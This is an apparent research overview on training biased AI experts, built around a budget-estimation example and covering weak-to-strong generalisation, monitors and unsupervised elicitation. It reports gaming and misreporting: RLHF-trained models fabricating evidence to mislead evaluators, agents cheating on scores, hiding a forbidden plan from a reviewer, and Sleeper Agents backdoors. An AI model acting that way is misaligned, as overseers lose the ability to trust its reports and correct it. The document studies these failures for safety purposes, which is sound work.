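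In practice the company doesn't know how strongly the AI prefers its own figure, so it would probably raise the penalty until the measured bias reached zero. On novel projects it measures the bias against its own estimates, which are 15 too low. The measured bias therefore starts at 23, and training passes through these stages:

| Correction so far | Measured bias | True bias | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
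| 0 | 23 | 8 | 208 |
| 8 | 15 | 0 | 144 |
| 16 | 7 | −8 | 208 |
| 23 | 0 | −15 | 369 |

The measured bias keeps falling until the end, but the loss is lowest about a third of the way through. By the end, the AI has learned the company's average error. Its budgets and the company's estimates are both $15,000 too low on average, so comparing them no longer shows a difference. A hundred novel projects get $1.5 million too little in total.

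Rewarding the AI for matching the company's estimates would have the same effect, since the estimate that matches them best on average is θ − 15. The AI's loss could be much higher if it also learned to predict the company's individual mistakes. If it reproduced them perfectly, its loss would be 3,825, the same as the company's.

The company could at least notice this over-correction. If the AI's mistakes follow a bell curve, the share of projects that run short would rise from 25% to about 89%. If the company's estimates were 15 too high instead, training would leave the AI's budgets 15 too high, and only about 11% of projects would run short, which the company might mistake for success.

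A correction lowers the loss only if the estimated bias has the right sign and is less than twice the true bias, which here means between 0 and 16. An estimate from 35 true answers easily meets this condition because it typically misses the true bias by about 2. The expected loss after correction is then about 148, close to the 144 that a perfect estimate would give.

Without true answers, the company can still make a cautious correction if it knows a limit on its own average error. If it is sure that its estimates are off by no more than 20 on average, the AI's bias is at least 3, and a correction of up to 6 can't increase the loss. A correction of 6 happens to give 148 here too. If the limit is 30, the bias could be negative, and no correction is sure to help.

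A single penalty rate also can't remove a bias that grows with the project. If the AI overshoots by 2 on projects of 100 and by 14 on projects of 500, correcting by 8 leaves it 6 too low on the small ones and 6 too high on the large ones. For a bias of the form b₀ + βθ, the company needs the reward −2b₀a − βa², whose penalty per dollar rises with the budget. In this example, β is 0.03 and b₀ is −1. The loss falls to 108 instead of 144. But the company needs true answers for projects of different sizes to estimate β.

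### Let a weaker monitor set the reward

A company may not want to set the reward itself. Bergemann and colleagues study a weak but more trusted AI that monitors a strong one. The monitor can't see the right decision, but it observes the strong AI's bias exactly, perhaps by reading its chain of thought. The monitor has its own bias w, so its preferred decision is θ + w.

If the monitor can choose any reward, it picks −2(b − w)a. The strong AI then chooses θ + w, and the human's loss is w². This matches the budget example, where w is the company's average error of −15 and b − w is 23, except that the monitor imposes its bias on purpose and the company does so by mistake.

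The human could give the monitor less power, letting it only approve the AI or replace its decision with a fixed default, or only limit which decisions the AI may make. Take a monitor with a bias of 0.1 and states between 0 and 1. The paper's formulas give these losses for the human:

| What the monitor controls | Strong AI has no bias | Strong AI has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or a default | 0 | 0.090 |
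| The set of permitted decisions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| The reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

If the chance that the strong AI is biased is below about 9%, the human does best with simple approval. Between 9% and 12%, permitted sets are best. Above 12%, the human does best by letting the monitor set the reward, even though the monitor's bias then passes to the AI. The human should give a monitor less power the more biased it is.

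Bergemann and colleagues then show how to get the monitor's knowledge without its bias. The human lets the monitor choose the strong AI's reward only from a fixed menu. Each reward on the menu matches a claim that the strong AI's bias is b̂, and it includes a penalty of −2b̂a for an ordinary decision a between 0 and 1. It also permits two absurd decisions, one far too high and one far too low. The human sets the payoffs for these two so that the strong AI chooses one of them only if the monitor's claim is wrong.

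Suppose the strong AI's bias is 0.3, the monitor's is 0.1, and the absurd decisions are 1.8 and −0.8. If the monitor claimed that the AI's bias was 0.2, the AI's decisions would be 0.1 too high, as the monitor prefers. But whenever the state θ is above 0.9, the AI would want to go beyond 1 and would choose 1.8. The monitor's expected loss would be about 0.056, compared with 0.010 if it is truthful. It therefore reports the true bias, and the strong AI chooses θ. The human only needs to know a limit on the monitor's bias.

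The result is impressive, but it solves a different problem from the company's. It makes a monitor that knows the bias reveal it. The company doesn't know the bias, and a monitor that sincerely but wrongly believed it was 23 would choose the reward for 23. With budgets between 0 and 1,000, the AI would then take the absurdly low option on any project that needed less than 15, just as if the monitor had lied.

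The same paper has a scheme for two AIs that needs no monitor. As with the company's agent and its rival, the difference between their decisions reveals only the difference between their biases. A designer who also knows how the biases are related can calculate both. For example, if one AI's bias is always a third of the other's, a difference of 12 means biases of 18 and 6. A reward that depends on both AIs' decisions can then cancel the two biases almost completely. But biases needn't follow such a rule, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the general case open.

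### Choose between less bias and less doubt

As long as the AI had full discretion, halving the budget agent's expected bias gained the company nothing, because the training left it less sure of the true figure. Bergemann and colleagues show that a cap on the AI's decisions changes the comparison. On their scale from 0 to 1, the best cap is

1 − √(average bias² + uncertainty²),

provided that no possible bias is too large. Their example has a range of training methods, and these are roughly the two best choices:

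| | Average bias | Uncertainty about it | Loss without a cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter training | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.106 | 0.056 |
| Heavier training | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.116 | 0.054 |

The company should choose the lighter training if it won't cap the AI, but heavier training is slightly better with a cap, because the cap limits the damage if the bias is high and does little if it is low. So a company that plans to cap its AI can accept more doubt about the bias in exchange for a lower average bias. It still has to know roughly how much doubt there is, and developers rarely have a good estimate of that.

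The company could also buy information about each case instead of correcting the expert. Ozbek analyses both kinds of spending together. The bank would lend above a 60% chance of repayment, but the loan officer lends only above 70%. If a credit report moves an applicant from 55% to 65%, the officer still refuses, so the report is worth buying only if the bank gets the officer to lower the threshold. In this case the two kinds of spending are complements. If the report moves applicants to 30% or 90%, the bank and the officer agree without any correction, so the report replaces it.

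Ozbek also proves that a principal who intervenes after the evidence on a case arrives does at least as well as one who commits to a level of correction beforehand. By waiting, the bank would pay to change the officer's mind only about applicants between 60% and 70%. To do this, it must know the officer's threshold, which the model assumes it does.

### Learn what the checker approves

The formulas so far treat the checker's average error as fixed, but training may change which of the checker's mistakes come up. For example, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the original model to score well with the reward model. The original model learns to produce answers that raters approve of, which can be wrong on hard cases.

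Suppose the true quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the checker's errors are independent of quality with a standard deviation of 2. If both follow bell curves, then on average only 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of a high score's advantage over the mean comes from the answer's quality, and the rest comes from the checker's error.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Some of the story training used ratings of similar answers, and some used general preferences from a public chatbot site. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

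| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs | 14 points | 31% → 46% | up 18 points |

Approval rose in all three settings, but the answers were hardly more correct. The trained story model invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the trained programming model wrote programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators wrote but failed harder ones. A probe that was nearly perfect at detecting a model with deliberately planted flaws did no better than chance on these models.

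Part of this evidence has not held up well. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and that the reward model never saw the story. When they fixed these flaws for the general-preference setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The original set-up had left it at about 50%.

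They retested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. When they put the flaws back, their newer model learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so the original result may depend partly on the older model.

The criticism weakens the case that ordinary RLHF does this much harm. But a reward model that was never given the story is much like a company judging a kind of project it has never run. Training taught the model to answer correctly only when the reward model could check the answers.

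*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies models deliberately trained to persuade. It reports that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts someone's beliefs substantially increases misbehaviour, including fabrication. Some of this is deception, and some is hallucination, where the model makes things up without apparent intent. The reward doesn't distinguish honest methods from dishonest ones. Telling the model which strategies to use, starting from a stronger model and adding honesty to the reward improved its behaviour and persuasiveness.

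Changing the checker may not be enough to stop this. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained to persuade one larger model also became more persuasive to two models from other companies, so it had learned something more general than one listener's weaknesses. The skill may be harmless, since the model also learned to give more information.

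### Stop before the proxy fails

In the budget table, quality improves and then gets worse while the measured bias keeps falling. Researchers call this over-optimisation of a proxy. The Gemini model that learned to write wrong solutions its judge would accept is one example. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured the effect on two tasks without clear right answers. The small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI safety. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

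As a benchmark, Ye and Benton trained each model directly on the expert's marks out of 100, which rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for experiment plans. They then replaced the expert with a weak grader, a copy of the model they were training. The expert's marks rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. At their peak, they had risen by about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans, or 8% and 39% of the benchmark gains. The peak came at very different times in different runs, so a trainer couldn't have known in advance when to stop. They found it by having the expert mark the model's work at regular intervals.

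Their remedy is to stop training, collect new written feedback from the expert on the model's latest answers, update the weak grader and continue. When they retrained the grader on this feedback, Haiku achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgements. Qwen achieved all of it with a third as many, and about 80% of it with as few as a twentieth. Changing only the grader's instructions recovered at most about 35%. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores, without the written comments, failed sooner.

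So a poor proxy can be useful for a while, if the trainer keeps comparing it with something better. Even the cheaper method needs thousands of expert judgements, because the grader has to learn what makes a good story. The company needs far fewer to estimate one number, but it should buy a new sample of true answers after training, because the old sample only shows how the AI behaved before. Ye and Benton's method also depends on an expert who can judge the work, and a principal may not have one for the hardest cases.

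### Train against failures that tests can measure

Training works much better when the failure is easy to measure. In an Anthropic fellowship project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) gave AI agents the job of correcting ten failures in other models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, social bias and overconfidence. Earlier that year, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026, *A3*) used a similar agent to reduce measured sycophancy and political bias.

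For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and comparing scores. A method's score combined three to five tests and was zero if the method failed to improve on any one of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test entirely secret. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

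The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved scores on the secret test. The methods the researchers selected helped on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison in Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic's summary.

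The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it. A more useful result for a principal is that training against only one test did not generalise. Several tests with different weaknesses are harder to pass without a real change in behaviour.

The study also tried a case closer to real development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, and used only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent had been optimising the Petri score, so the 65% is weaker evidence about other behaviour than the secret tests are.

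The researchers found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of those agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score, while others copied a test's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor detected.

Three months earlier, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at AISI had argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this kind of success would be much harder to achieve on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. The paper is mainly about AI agents that do safety research, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe, but its argument applies to any expert who learns from a reviewer's approval. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are mostly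 ones they miss.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training then removes the share of each kind that reviewers catch, 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain.

| | Errors | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 74 | 26 |
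| After training | 26 | 9 | 17 |

Training cut the AI's errors by 74%, but the errors reviewers catch fell by 88%, which overstates the improvement. Reviewers now miss about two-thirds of its errors, up from a quarter. This example assumes that training creates no new errors. The results would be worse if the AI also learned to persuade the reviewers.

Bowkis and colleagues add that more evidence may not help if it shares a flaw. Suppose each of ten studies would miss a dangerous fault half the time. If the studies were independent, all ten would miss it about once in a thousand times. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is, they all miss the fault at least 10% of the time. This shared error is like the checker's average error, but it affects a whole body of research. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but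 with a dangerous AI they might expose it too late.

Their paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch. It doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who cite it and limit their claims to faults with existing tests. The two papers differ on how many important faults can have a good test. The first version of Chen and colleagues' study, the blog post *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version says that pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations decide it, and its title no longer contains the word "Reliably". Calling the benchmarks objective was too strong, since an AI judge marks some of the tests and can have an average error of its own.

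A recent case suggests the gap matters outside experiments. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, probably because of better training. Yet in its checks before release, it had not detected misalignment as severe as it found in the assessment. It has since added tests for those behaviours.

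## Train on cases that can be checked and rely on the lesson carrying over

Chen and colleagues could remove faults by training because they had good tests for them. The company has a good test only for routine projects, but it delegates the novel ones. Researchers have tried three ways to train an expert for cases without a good test.

| Strategy | What the AI trains on | What has to be true for it to work |
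|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard generalisation | Routine cases with right answers | What the AI learns on routine cases also applies to hard ones |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Hard cases with a weaker checker's answers | The AI learns what the checker is aiming at and ignores the checker's mistakes |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Hard cases with no answers, only a demand that the AI's answers fit together | The right answers stand out among all the sets of answers that fit together |

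All three treat training as a way to draw out knowledge the AI already has. Training could therefore remove an excess that the budget agent adds knowingly, but not one already in its sincere estimate.

Easy-to-hard generalisation is the simplest of the three. Suppose training removes c from the AI's bias on routine projects, and a share k of that correction carries over to novel ones. If the bias on novel projects was b, it becomes

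b − k × c.

If the bias is 8 on both routine and novel projects, full carry-over (k = 1) removes it from both, and half carry-over (k = 0.5) leaves a bias of 4 on novel projects. If the bias on novel projects was 20, full carry-over still leaves 12, and if it was 0, full carry-over creates a bias of −8. The company can measure c, the bias on routine projects, but it can't learn k or b, the bias on novel projects, from those routine projects.

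### How much a weak teacher can teach

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the second strategy at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Nobody could test that directly, so they put a small model in the place of the person:

1. They trained a small model on true answers. This is the weak teacher.
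2. The teacher answered new questions, and a much stronger model, the student, trained on those answers, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the strong model on true answers, to see how well it could do.

They scored the result by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong model trained on true answers − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 78% and the copy trained on true answers 90%, the PGR is 18/30 = 0.6. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as the copy trained on true answers. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same score.

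The students were models from the GPT-4 family, and they almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR from the teacher's answers alone | PGR with the best additions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | About 0.25 with the smallest teacher, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Higher, with models of intermediate size as steps |
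| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The third task is closest to the company's problem, because it is about what people want, and it had the worst results. Reaching 0.3 to 0.4 also required stopping the training at the best moment, which the researchers could find only by looking at the true answers.

The gain on language questions came from a confidence term, which rewards the student for sticking to its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher. Without it, students copied many of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their teachers much more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 75%, both can be right on at most 60%, so they must share a mistake on at least 15%. When the gap between the models was large,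 the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that the main limits are the teacher's quality and too much training on its answers.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but Burns and colleagues warned that this might not hold for future models. Their students had little training in imitating small models, whereas a future model trained on human text may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the errors. The training text probably also covered many of the test tasks, which would have made the students' knowledge easier to draw out.

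A high PGR can also hide a bias. In the budget example, the company is the teacher and has a loss of 3,825, while an AI trained on true answers has a loss of 144. An AI trained until it matches the company's estimates on average is 15 too low and has a loss of 369. Its PGR is (3,825 − 369) / (3,825 − 144) = 0.94. The untrained agent, with its bias of 8, would score 0.98. Both scores are high because most of the company's loss comes from scattered mistakes, which neither AI makes. An AI with a PGR of 0.97 could have a bias of about 10, which is more than the agent started with.

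### Nine AI agents search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to have AI agents improve these methods. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and could send predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

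*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), the technical account of the study, explains how several of the methods work. One, which scored 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines the teacher's answer with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student thinks there is a 30% chance that answer A is better, and the teacher picks A. If the teacher picks A in 90% of the cases where A is better and 10% of those where it isn't, the chance rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 79%. If those figures are 60% and 40%, it rises only to 39%, and the method rejects the teacher's answer. The method learns the teacher's reliability without true answers, but it needs a student whose own opinions are informative.

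The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on tasks the agents hadn't used in their search: judging whether maths solutions and code were correct.

| PGR | Chat preferences | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' best method | 0.23 | – | about half of 0.47 |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second method | – | 0.75 | Made results worse |

A test with Anthropic's production training system and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave an improvement of 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic says that it tried only one idea with simple scoring, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail at scale. The two accounts differ on which idea was tested. Anthropic's page calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues attribute the result to the student model's own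 predictions, which were too weak on the production data to correct the teacher's answers.

The agents also tried to game the score. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Agents could also read right answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks. Some of the shortcuts in maths and coding still worked on test questions of a different kind, although testing on such questions is a common way to catch shortcuts.

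Even honest agents had help that the company wouldn't have on novel projects. They could submit as many predictions as they liked to a server that checked them against the right answers, so they could discard any method that copied too many of the teacher's errors. The company could search for a method on projects with known budgets and then apply it to novel ones. The best evidence on how well that would work is the drop from 0.97 to 0.47 on code and the unclear result in production.

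### Which of the teacher's mistakes the student learns

As in the company's own comparisons, more answers average out the teacher's random mistakes but not its average error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a student is more likely to beat its teacher if it comes close to the average of all the teachers that could have trained it. If many people could have made the company's estimates, with the same average error and independent random mistakes, averaging their estimates would reduce the loss from 3,825 to 15² = 225, still worse than the untrained agent's 208.

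Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate how much of the teacher's error gets through. They split it into a part that the student can reproduce from what it knows about each case and a part that it can't. With enough examples, the student filters out the second part and learns the first in full:

student's loss = its loss if trained on true answers + the average square of the part it can reproduce.

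Any student can learn to be 15 too low on every project, so the company's average error passes to the student, and the formula gives 144 + 225 = 369 as before. But the rest of the company's error may not be random. Suppose half of the novel projects are abroad, and the company sets those 75 too low and the others 45 too high. The company is still 15 too low on average and its loss is still 3,825, but the AI can see which projects are abroad, so it can learn to copy both errors.

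| The company's errors on novel projects | Company's loss | AI's loss after training on its estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 too low on average, the rest random with a spread of 60 | 3,825 | 369 |
| 75 too low abroad and 45 too high at home | 3,825 | 3,969 |
| 30 too high on average, the rest random with a spread of 10 | 1,000 | 1,044 |

The company in the last row is the most accurate of the three, but the company in the first row is a much better teacher. Li and Cai's proof covers simple students, such as a model in which only the final layer is trained, and doesn't extend to full retraining of a language model.

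Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which training on biased answers leaves an error that more data can't remove. Label refinement, in which the strong model reads the weak answers and writes improved ones to train on, also leaves such an error, because the strong model doesn't have exact information about how the weak answers are biased. They describe a procedure that would avoid the error, but say it is idealised and may not be practical.

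The mix of cases matters too. A spurious correlation is a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. For example, photos of cows usually show pasture and photos of camels usually show desert, so a model may learn to recognise the background rather than the animal. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, varied the share of unusual photos, such as cows in a desert, in the teacher's training data and in the photos it labelled for the student. In theory, if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels, the student always beats the teacher. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares.

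Suppose unusual photos make up 40% of the teacher's training data, 10% of the student's, and 50% of the test. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the error due to backgrounds is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the teacher and (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 for the student. The student's other advantages may not make up for this larger error.

Experiments on four sets of images agreed with the theory. When the teacher had trained on very few unusual photos, students gained if their own photos were just as unbalanced, and gained less as their photos became more balanced. So a more balanced sample can make the student worse if the teacher's sample was unbalanced. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a milder penalty for contradicting the teacher, improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The experiments changed only the final layer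 of image models, so the numbers may not carry over to language models.

The company faces the same mismatch, because it learned to estimate mostly on routine projects. If the AI learned a single correction for all projects from the company's estimates, its own estimates would be 3 too low on every project when 20% of the projects were novel, and 12 too low when 80% were.

### When the student trusts itself more

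One remedy is to give the teacher's answers less weight, as the confidence term does. This helps if the student is mostly right where the teacher is wrong. It is dangerous where the teacher is close to guessing, because rewarding confidence strengthens whatever answer the student already favors.

In the budget example, the student's own view contains the very bias that the company wants to remove. If training gives a weight w to the company's estimates and the rest to the AI's own, the remaining bias is

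(1 − w) × 8 − w × 15 = 8 − 23w.

The two errors cancel at a weight of about 0.35. The company can't find that weight from the estimates and the budgets, because they show only the difference of 23.

Li and Cai prove a general version of this. They construct two situations that have the same teachers, students and unlabelled examples, but in which the best ways to weight the teachers are opposite. Without true answers, any rule for choosing the weights is wrong in at least one of the two. Disagreement between teachers doesn't help, since it can't reveal an error they share.

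They also show that the company can choose among several teachers using a few true answers. It needs only enough to compare the students each teacher would produce, which may be far fewer than it would need to train the AI. With two teachers, it has to estimate a single number.

### Train on coherence alone

Unsupervised elicitation avoids the teacher's mistakes by having no teacher. The best-known method comes from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with "yes" as the answer and once with "no". It then trains a probe on the model's internal activity to give each version a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. The probe tries to minimise

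(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)².

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second stops it from answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method assumes that truth is one of the few things in a model's activity that behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this assumption is false. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by giving p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when the feature is present, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 when it isn't. The two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the probe is perfectly coherent and its penalty is zero, even though it has nothing to do with the truth. They also proved that, with a small correction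 to the penalty, any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its penalty.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested whether training finds them. They used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes detected the word instead. When they added a line saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes detected Alice's opinion. Two simpler unsupervised methods failed in the same way. The researchers concluded that these methods find whatever is most prominent in the model's activity.

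Alice is a fair stand-in for a manager. If a project file makes the manager's expectation clear, the probe could learn to detect it.

### Three realistic difficulties

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the earlier successes of these methods may have depended on convenient test data. In many of the data sets, no feature stood out more than the truth, right and wrong answers were equally common, and every question had an answer. They built data sets without these advantages and used them to test both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on Llama 3.1 models.

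The unsupervised methods included probes like the one above and prompts that contained the model's own earlier answers as examples. The easy-to-hard method trained a probe on labelled examples of which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder task. The researchers also tried mixing the two approaches and combining up to 256 probes into one.

| Difficulty | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
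| Something is more prominent than the truth | Pick the correct one of two maths solutions when a character in the prompt agrees with one of them at random | Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy |
| | Say whether a political statement is true | All methods except one kind of combined probe followed its political leaning more than its truth |
| Nearly all examples are of one kind | Tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe | Only easy-to-hard scored above 0.75, with 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller |
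| Some questions have no right answer | Judge maths solutions mixed with political opinions | Methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths |

Each score for commands is the chance that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. Easy-to-hard did better here because it never used the unbalanced examples. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that, in the last test, one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

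No method was reliable on any of the three difficulties. Combining methods helped in some tests and not in others. Surprisingly, some unsupervised probes did just as well in maths when every training example was wrong. The study didn't cover the weak-to-strong methods above or methods that retrain the whole model, and some of its data sets are artificial. But Canavan and colleagues point out that people would use these methods mainly where they have no true answers, so a failure might go unnoticed until it did serious damage.

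Their tests also gave the unsupervised probes an advantage. A probe that separates true from false doesn't identify which side is true, so the researchers chose the direction that best matched the true answers. In real use, someone would have to supply that information.

### A bias that appears only in hard cases

Suppose the budget agent has no bias on routine projects and adds 20 on novel ones. Training on routine projects with the right answers can't remove this bias, because the agent's budgets there are already right on average. In the formula b − k × c, the correction c is zero, so the bias stays at 20 however well the lesson carries over. This holds whether the agent pads novel budgets knowingly or by mistake. An agent that always reports its best estimate scores the same on routine projects as one that does so except on novel projects, so the training doesn't favour either.

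Training on the company's estimates of novel projects changes the agent's budgets for those projects, but it replaces the agent's bias with the company's. The bias goes from 20 to −15, and the loss falls from 544 to 369. As with correcting the agent by an estimated bias, this helps only if the company's average error is smaller than the agent's bias.

Requiring coherence might catch a fixed excess of 20, but, like the earlier check on joint budgets, it would miss an excess proportional to the project's size.

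The company could extend the agent's training in small steps to the hardest projects it can still check. This resembles the chain of intermediate models that helped Burns and colleagues with chess, though in their early tests it helped little on language questions and not at all on people's preferences. Whether the approach works also depends on where the bias begins. If the company can check projects up to a novelty score of 3 and the agent starts to pad them at 4, the agent will look unbiased on every project the company can check. The company would have to buy true answers for projects beyond 3 to find that bias.

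## Test whether training removed the bias or hid it

Suppose the company trains the budget agent on routine projects, and its measured bias on them falls from 8 to 0. The agent may now aim for the right budget on every project. But it may have changed only its routine budgets, or only the budgets it expects someone to check. All three would give a measured bias of 0, because that is what the training rewarded.

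*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this argument. A model that behaves differently under test may have learned a habit that doesn't carry over, or it may pursue different aims in the two settings. Test results alone can't show which. Any regular difference between test prompts and real ones, such as their structure, is enough to let a model behave differently under test.

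In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the model looked safer.

### Keep one measure out of training

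The company should keep at least one measure out of training and apply it before and after. For novel projects, the obvious choice is a sample of true answers, but the company can measure the change in bias before it buys any. It can keep a copy of the old agent, give both versions the same novel projects, and subtract the old budgets from the new ones. The right budget for each project cancels, as in the paired test, so about 70 projects are enough to measure the change to within 4. If routine budgets have fallen by 8 and novel ones haven't moved, the correction didn't carry over to novel projects.

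If the novel budgets have fallen too, that is an improvement only if they were too high to begin with. To find out, the company needs true answers. Here are three outcomes with the same training score:

| What the training did | Bias on routine projects | Change in novel budgets | Bias on novel projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the bias everywhere | 8 → 0 | −8 | 8 → 0 |
| Corrected routine projects only | 8 → 0 | 0 | 8 → 8 |
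| Lowered every budget, though novel ones had no bias | 8 → 0 | −8 | 0 → −8 |

The true answers should come from projects that the company didn't use to set the correction. Suppose the agent's budgets were 10 too high on average in a sample of 35 projects, so the company set a penalty of 10, but the true bias was 8. If the agent repeated its mistakes on those 35 projects, its budgets for them would now look unbiased, but its budgets for other projects would be 2 too low on average.

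The held-out measure should also have different errors from the one used in training. If the outside firm prices projects from the same outdated list as the company's staff, an agent that has learned the list's errors will pass both checks. The share of projects that run short of money is a cruder measure, but it doesn't depend on a price list.

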